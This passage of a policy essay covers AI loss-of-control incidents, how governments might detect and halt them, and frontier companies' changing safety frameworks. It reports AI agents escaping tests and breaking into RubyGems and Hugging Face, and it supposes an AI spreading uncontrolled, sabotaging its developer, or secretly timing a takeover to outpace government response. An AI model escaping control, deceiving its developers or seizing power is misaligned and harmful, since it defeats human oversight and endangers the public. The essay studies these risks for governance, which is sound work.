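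Developers also have some freedom to decide what to report. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that companies now choose how, when and what to disclose after their AI breaks out of a test. In California, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, although some cases of a model deceiving its developer count even if nobody is killed or injured. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the act required a report on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face but may not cover future incidents.

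Governments can look for warning signs themselves. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) borrows the idea of "indications and warning" from intelligence work, where analysts watch for signs of an attack before it happens. The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts who can alert its AI Office to dangerous models. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test leading models, which can reveal a dangerous ability before anyone uses it but can't detect a model that has already escaped control. A document from the Council of the EU cites the British institute's finding that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI can complete alone has been doubling over months rather than years.

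### Tracing it to a model

RubyGems, a site where programmers share Ruby code, stopped accepting new accounts for four days from May 12, 2026, and removed more than 500 malicious files. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in September that its AI systems had infiltrated the site. OpenAI said the systems had used the site only to reach the internet for harmless tasks. The Commission told Euractiv that the company had not filed a formal incident report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

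The site's operators could close registration and delete files without knowing who was responsible, but fixing the cause was up to the AI's developer. Similar OpenAI systems broke into Hugging Face in July. If someone had traced the RubyGems incident to OpenAI within days, the company might have tightened its tests before then.

Tracing an attack usually matters most when a person has misused the AI, because the police need to find that person and the developer needs to know which account to close. An attacker who stays hidden can try again. It may also be hard to tell whether a person is behind an attack.

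*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise on this problem that RAND ran four times from spring 2025. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US officials and the rest analysts, played the president's senior security advisers for two hours. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who had launched it. In the second half, set a week later, investigators had traced it to uncontrolled AI agents that were spreading around the world.

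The participants' plans depended on who they thought was responsible. If China had attacked, they wanted to act quickly to prevent further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan. If an AI was acting alone, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They thought it would be very difficult to do both, so if the United States wrongly blamed China in the first week, it could lose the help it needed from China in the second. They also identified some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and better defending critical infrastructure.

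### The authority to order a stop

Legal authority matters most for accidents, because a company that has made a mistake will usually obey an order to stop if someone is entitled to give one. Without such an order, the company may keep running the same kind of test until a more serious accident happens.

The EU has had broad powers over general-purpose AI models since August 2, 2026. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the EU's AI Office evaluate a model and lets the Commission request access to it, including its source code. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

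Neither article sets a timetable for emergencies. The AI Office has to consult a board of member states before it evaluates a model, and the Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A request to restrict or recall a model doesn't explicitly require an evaluation first. As written, the law might let the Commission request a recall sooner than it could request a smaller fix.

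The response to the summer's break-ins has taken months. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. In early December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. That pace may be fine for deciding whether a company broke the law, but it would be far too slow for an AI that was still spreading.

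The EU is also short of staff. The unit responsible for the new powers had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The European Commission doesn't expect a separate European capacity for evaluating models to be ready until 2027.

It is also unclear whether the powers cover models that a company is still testing. The act exempts research, and Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, describes it as product legislation built around ideas such as "placing on the market". The Commission maintains that developers' duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports both views. It also reports a practical objection from Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, that a company told to withdraw a model can say it has already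 shut that model down and now uses another. If the way the company runs its tests caused the accident, the accident could then happen again.

The US government has shown that it can act much faster. In June it imposed export controls over a bypass that Anthropic considered minor, which led the company to disconnect every Fable 5 customer for nearly three weeks. Stopping a model quickly helps only if officials have correctly identified the danger.

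Other American measures work more slowly. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). An investigation like this may make companies more careful, but it isn't designed to contain an incident within hours. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, but SB 53 doesn't empower the state to shut down a model. The American and British testing institutes began as partners to developers rather than as regulators.

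### Carrying out the order and repairing the damage

A state's ability to carry out an order matters most for uncontrolled survival, because officials may have to reach thousands of device owners instead of one developer.

In all four runs of RAND's exercise, participants wanted to shut down the infected machines without turning off everything else, but they thought the US government was poorly equipped to do so. They didn't know which machines were most vulnerable, and foreign companies had made many of the robots. In one run, participants pointed out that the AI might have compromised the communications needed to coordinate a response. Smith and colleagues report that an effective response might be "nearly impossible" once the agents had spread that far.

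The exercise can't show how likely this outcome is, because its designers decided in advance that the agents would escape and spread. It is better evidence that the United States lacked plans to find, track and shut down compromised machines, since participants with years of government experience said so.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer had government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed definition of a crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks, and acting against the company meant admitting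 that the government had backed the wrong model.

In the second half, a competitor released an equally capable model with open weights and few safeguards. The officials lost most of their leverage because no company could withdraw the downloaded copies. Stronger legal powers over developers would not have solved this problem.

Governments began practising for AI incidents fairly recently. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes the first US federal AI exercise with companies, held in June 2024. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that very little research addresses what to do after an AI begins operating outside human control. The most extreme proposals for stopping such an AI would themselves do great damage. 112.ua's *Rand Corporation on the AI disaster response plan*, which retells a Vox article, lists an internet shutdown, a nuclear electromagnetic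 pulse and the use of one AI to destroy another. A government with only these options might wait too long to act because it feared the damage they would cause.

Repair matters most for accidents and cyberattacks, because people can often restore what they lost. A power cut of a few hours is a nuisance, but after several days hospitals may run out of fuel for their generators. Participants in all four RAND runs wanted backup systems for essential services such as finance, food and health care. Such systems would reduce the damage from an attack even if nobody found out who was responsible.

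### One model in many countries

A model could be inside the useful-but-safe range in Country A and past the upper edge in Country B. Its developer might sell it only in A, but that would protect B only if the people who cause the harm live in B. For attacks over the internet, the location of the victims matters more than that of the customers, because a criminal in A could use the model to attack hospitals in B.

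Harms that spread are even harder to confine to one country. Country A could remove every infected device within its borders in nine days and still face attacks from the 32,768 devices in country B. Before selling a model that could cause such harm worldwide, a developer would have to consider the slowest-responding country the harm could reach, even if it had no customers there. For a local harm, such as phone fraud in one language, the developer could instead restrict certain features or languages.

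Countries also depend on one another to stop a model at its source. The Council of the EU notes that companies develop frontier cyber capabilities mainly outside the EU. The Commission can keep a model off the European market, but it can't switch off a data centre in Virginia. If an AI began sabotaging its American developer, Europeans would rely mostly on the company and the US government to notice and respond. European governments can still prepare their own networks and backups.

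China relies partly on checking AI models before release. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) explains that developers of generative AI able to influence public opinion or mobilise people must register their models and pass a security assessment. An early check leaves less to do in an emergency, provided it tests for the relevant danger. The assessment also requires models to uphold "core socialist values", which has little to do with dangers such as an AI copying itself.

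### When the state is the danger

A government strong enough to stop a rogue AI can also use its powers against its own people. If every car and robot had a remote shutdown switch, officials could disable the vehicles of people travelling to a protest. A leader planning a coup could order rivals to turn off their AI systems while keeping the government's own. Participants in two of the RAND runs raised civil rights concerns about shutdown switches. A stronger state could therefore raise the upper edge of the safe range if "dangerous" means that an AI could survive uncontrolled, but lower it if "dangerous" means that insiders could misuse the AI.

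This argument is good against shutdown switches, which give officials a lot of control over citizens, but weak against incident reports and offline backups, which give them little. Courts could review emergency orders within days, and the orders could expire unless a court renewed them. Officials could also be required to publish their reasons, which would have helped Anthropic's customers judge whether the June order was justified.

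### When response comes too late

A fast response can't help after an AI has irreversibly taken power. Apollo Research found that some definitions of loss of control emphasise situations with no clear path to regaining it, where a fast response would be no help either. But an AI might need time to reach that point. If 30 days passed between its first noticeable act and the point where people could no longer stop it, Country A could stop the takeover with its nine-day response, while Country B would be 15 days too late. In the takeover formula, a fast response lowers P(success | attempt).

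This protection works best near the upper edge, where an AI has only slow and visible routes to power. A more capable AI might prepare in secret and then take power in a day, too fast even for Country A. It could also learn how quickly governments respond and wait until it could beat them. Better monitoring inside AI companies might then help more than faster emergency orders, because officials can't respond until someone notices what the AI is doing.

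## Can a fixed capability limit work if danger depends on the setting?

A company that promises to stop at some level of capability has to name the level in advance for the promise to be binding. But the upper edge of the useful but safe range depends on security, users, outside defences and how fast governments respond, all of which can change before the company has to keep its promise.

Suppose models become dangerous above a capability level that ranges from 6 to 14, depending on the setting. A limit of 6 is safe everywhere but gives up eight points of useful capability in the best setting. A limit of 10 gives up less but permits dangerous models in settings where the threshold is below 10. A company could instead judge each case as it arises, but then it is free to reach whatever judgement suits it. Anthropic has tried both fixed limits and case-by-case judgement.

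### From a promise to pause to an argued case

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of safeguards the company needed in place before its models reached a certain capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if capability outruns the safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures that kept the risk acceptable.

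The rules had started to loosen by then. The first version specified tests in advance. In October 2024, Anthropic instead required itself to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, because its most accurate tests changed too often to specify beforehand. SaferAI, a nonprofit that grades companies' safety frameworks, called the new version a step backwards because it defined thresholds and safeguards less precisely. A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that the evidence now went to a chief executive with a huge incentive to deploy.

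In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. It explained that the standard was mainly meant to stop large numbers of people from getting an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than a theft. That may be right, but Anthropic relaxed the requirement just as it was about to apply its ASL-3 protections for the first time.

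Version 3.0, of February 24, 2026, went much further.

| Question | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if safeguards fall behind capability? | Anthropic pauses | Anthropic makes no general promise to pause |
| What do stronger models require? | Higher safety levels, mostly still undefined | A "strong argument" that risk is contained, as a recommendation to the whole industry |
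| What does Anthropic promise regardless of its rivals? | In principle, every safeguard, subject to an escape clause | Roughly its existing protections, plus research and reporting |
| What does it publish? | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals |

Anthropic kept its existing protections, and in April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. In a Risk Report, Anthropic has to estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, state whether models have crossed the recommended thresholds, and explain why the benefits justify the risk. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead.

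### Why Anthropic gave up the fixed levels

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change. The first was a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds, in which it could not show whether the risk was low or high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the results came in. The second was a political climate that favoured competitiveness over safety rules. The third was that a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards needed at higher levels, such as security against the most capable states.

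Anthropic justified Version 3.0 by pointing to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, added a reason to do with honesty. Declaring that a model had crossed the next line would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down, which would have badly hurt the company and, he thought, done the public little good. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he describes an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think the company made unreasonable judgements. But two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of a threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, while admitting that such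 judgements were becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

Karnofsky also thinks that a safety target works best when it is ambitious but achievable. Resistance to jailbreaks was such a target. Security against states was so far out of reach that it mostly encouraged long shots or hope that the requirement would not apply soon. He believes that some rivals would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity, but that a unilateral pause could still be right in some future circumstances.

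These objections are separate. Ambiguity and pressure are a problem for any limit that requires developers to give up a lot and has no good test for whether it has been reached, even if the limit fits its setting perfectly. The collective action problem arises whenever a limit binds only one company, however easy the limit is to measure. Neither objection shows that a limit with a good test would fail if it applied to every developer.

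### What the critics said

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis, Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the policy and became more positive. They worry most about the loss of the pause commitment. Breaking it would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, and there will probably be less scrutiny of a report in which the risk is described as unacceptable but deployment is still defended. They also doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

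Their most useful observation is that Anthropic changed its starting point. Under the old policy, it started with a high level of future safeguards and could lower it if competitors did less. Now it starts lower and will do more only if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead. The two policies would result in the same safeguards if everyone knew exactly what competitors were doing, but nobody does, so the starting point matters a great deal.

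Williams and Freund also list inexpensive promises that Anthropic could have made whatever its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability. They fear that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

Other critics were harsher. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that Anthropic promises to make a good argument, but "They decide what is a good argument." A commenter on Karnofsky's post reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving this impression, although the policy had always allowed revisions. The commenter had long argued that security against state hackers was unachievable and that Anthropic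 would change the requirement before having to meet it. If the commenter was right, the old limit protected people less than it seemed to.

Williams and Freund argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Fudan University (2026) reports that in June Anthropic called on the major laboratories to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, days after it reportedly filed confidentially for a stock market listing at a valuation near $1 trillion. Some observers connected the two. An appeal for a joint pause fits the new policy, but a company gives up little by making one unless the others agree.

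### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic's old escape clause had broadened over time. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The 2024 version applied if any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, which could easily happen in a competitive industry.

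The current policy allows Anthropic to justify going ahead partly by arguing that its systems add little risk. If it does so when the industry's total risk is high, it must compare its safeguards with its rivals' and describe what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If the argument is a major part of the justification, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company, must both approve the report.

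OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and to share evidence of this. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, welcomes the promise to share evidence but does not trust OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger.

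Google's rule for misuse makes an allowance for similar public models with few protections, but its rule for models that can accelerate AI research does not. There is good reason for the difference. A criminal who can already use one unguarded model may gain little from a second, but an AI that sabotages its developer does so whether or not a rival's AI is also dangerous.

For example, suppose rivals create a 10% chance of an AI takeover, and a careful company would add an independent 1%. The total is 10.9%, so the company raises the risk by 0.9 percentage points, nearly its full 1%. The company could still justify going ahead if its presence made its rivals safer, for instance through shared research, but it would have to lower their risk to about 9.1% just to keep the total at 10%.

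Google's security rule is looser. For both misuse and AI research, the company may accept security below its recommended level if it is at least as strong as what other developers apply to similar models. If every company used that test, all of them could stay below the recommended level indefinitely.

But Anthropic has also committed to delaying development if it has a clear lead and cannot show that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments and it has not yet matched them. Both commitments apply only to models past its automated research threshold, and in August the company judged that it had not reached that threshold. They also don't cover a close race with one careless competitor, which is the case that worries Anthropic most.

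### How small steps raise the total

Suppose six developers each release four models a year, and each accepts a release if it raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by no more than a tenth of its current value. If every release uses the full allowance, 24 releases multiply the risk by 1.1²⁴, or about 9.8, so a risk of 0.1% becomes almost 1%. A developer that counted only its own four releases would calculate an increase of 46%.

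If risk doubles with each step of capability, the highest level that the rule permits rises by 3.3 steps in that year. That would be reasonable if outside defences had improved tenfold, because the total risk would be about unchanged. But the rule permits the same releases even if nobody has patched anything. In that case, the companies' working limit rises above the real upper edge of the safe range, which has not moved.

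Safeguards can also drift. Suppose companies A and B have equally capable models, and all attackers use whichever model is less protected. As in the earlier example about stolen weights, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.1 a year if nothing stops the attackers.

| Situation | Attempts A misses | Attempts B misses | Successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies are strict | 1% | 1% | 0.001 |
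| B loosens its safeguards | 1% | 20% | 0.02 |
| A loosens too, but stays stricter than B | 19% | 20% | 0.02 |
| B becomes strict again | 19% | 1% | 0.019 |

A's decision adds nothing to the risk at the time, and it satisfies a rule to stay more protective than the rival. But it removes nearly all the benefit of B's later repair, which would have brought the figure back to 0.001 if A had stayed strict, so B now has little reason to make the repair. Each company can truthfully argue that its own weak safeguards hardly matter because the other's are weak too.

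The drift may be slower, because real attackers do not all find the weakest model and companies compete for customers who want safety. Publishing the total risk would also make the drift easier to notice. Anthropic's policy partly requires this, since its Risk Reports must acknowledge a significant absolute risk even when the company's own contribution is small. But the policy sets no level of total risk above which a company can no longer rely on the argument that it adds little.

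### What a fixed limit can do

Outsiders can check whether a company has followed a precise rule. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests had omitted basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities. It could easily identify the late tests as a breach because the policy set a specific deadline, but a breach of the duty to make a "strong argument" would be harder for anyone to identify. The three-day delay probably made no difference to anyone's safety, however, and Anthropic responded by extending the interval to six months.

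A fixed limit is also harder to argue away when a model is finished, customers are waiting and a competitor has just released something similar. People in that position can nearly always find a reason to make an exception. If they set the limit beforehand, they at least have to break or rewrite a public rule, which others will notice.

A fixed limit also doesn't have to rely on a forecast of defences, whereas Google's security recommendation for cyberattacks does. If the defences come late, a company that relied on the forecast has already exposed people to harm, when keeping to a fixed limit would have lost it some business. For irreversible damage, this is a strong argument for setting the limit low.

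But rewording a limit can change what it covers. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons first concerned harm far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May 2026 it has concerned harm comparable to or worse than COVID-19, which makes it stricter in that respect. In July, Anthropic also clarified that a model would not cross its threshold for automated research if AI made research dramatically faster but other factors slowed progress enough to keep the overall pace constant. The company reasons that progress would then probably continue at the same pace instead of accelerating. So this apparent limit on ability depends partly on the setting, and the same AI could cross it when chips are plentiful but not when they are scarce.

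### What judgement in each case can do

A case-by-case decision can account for safeguards that work, so a vetted safety team does not have to lose useful help because of a limit that suits the public.

Judgement can also be stricter than a fixed limit. Under its framework, Google treats a model that reaches none of its thresholds as an acceptable risk for further development and deployment. That is sensible for a weak chatbot, but a model far below every threshold could still do great damage if someone let it run a power grid alone. A reviewer who asked about the setting would have a reason to refuse that use.

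The weakness is that the developer usually judges its own case. Anthropic's policy requires outside review only if a model passes the automated research threshold and the public report omits information that matters to the assessment. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. METR critically reviewed part of the August report before that requirement applied. A simple pass or fail result would have given METR much less to criticise. But the policy attaches no consequence to an unfavourable review, so this openness protects people only if someone acts on what they learn.

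### Rules between the two

Some rules set limits that depend on both a model's abilities and its setting. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI, for example, depends on how heavily people rely on a model and what the model can access. For misuse, the company's 2024 policy set different requirements for different settings once a model needed ASL-3 protections. General release required intensive attempts to break the model's safeguards, while internal use and release to trusted users required access controls and monitoring.

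A regulator could extend this into a grid with abilities in the rows and settings in the columns. A model that can guide a novice to a weapon might be allowed for vetted users on well-guarded servers, allowed for the public only with tested classifiers, and forbidden as open weights. The grid would still be fixed in advance, and inspectors could check much of it more easily than they can check capability, by counting users, testing security and seeing whether people review the model's work.

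A setting can change without a new model. Staff might give an old model wider permissions, and there would be no release to prompt anyone to check the grid. Google repeats its capability assessment when a new version has meaningful new abilities, but that alone would not catch an old model being used in a riskier job. A rule about settings therefore has to require a new check when the use changes.

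Other rules trigger a review without forbidding anything. Google sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels. When a model reaches one, the company assesses how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response. If the model still seems far from that level and its risk acceptable, Google may move the alert threshold. This avoids repeated false alarms, but it could also let the limit drift, so Google ought to publish its reasons for each move.

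Google's tracked levels also trigger an early assessment. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI researcher, calls them good practice that other companies should copy. It also describes the tracked level for stealth as vague and criticises the framework for not specifying who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

Anthropic used a simpler trigger when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, promising a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than that one, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold that would have required a report. Comparing two models is easier than deciding whether one of them could replace a junior researcher. A report was also cheap enough that Anthropic had little reason to fudge the comparison. If a halt costs a company $1 billion and a review costs $1 million, a thousand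 unnecessary reviews cost as much as one unnecessary halt, so the company can set the trigger for a review much earlier.

A review must still be able to end in a refusal, and a company under pressure is badly placed to reject its own plans. Anthropic thinks its recommendations would work best if third parties decided which developers must make a safety argument and whether the argument is good enough. Karnofsky compares this to how the US Food and Drug Administration handles medicines, where the company makes the case and the agency decides. The same rule would then bind competitors, which removes much of the reason for marginal-risk clauses. Measuring dangerous abilities would be no easier, and a similar agency for AI would need access to models that companies use only internally. But it could add up the increases in risk from every developer's releases, which no single company has the information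 to do.
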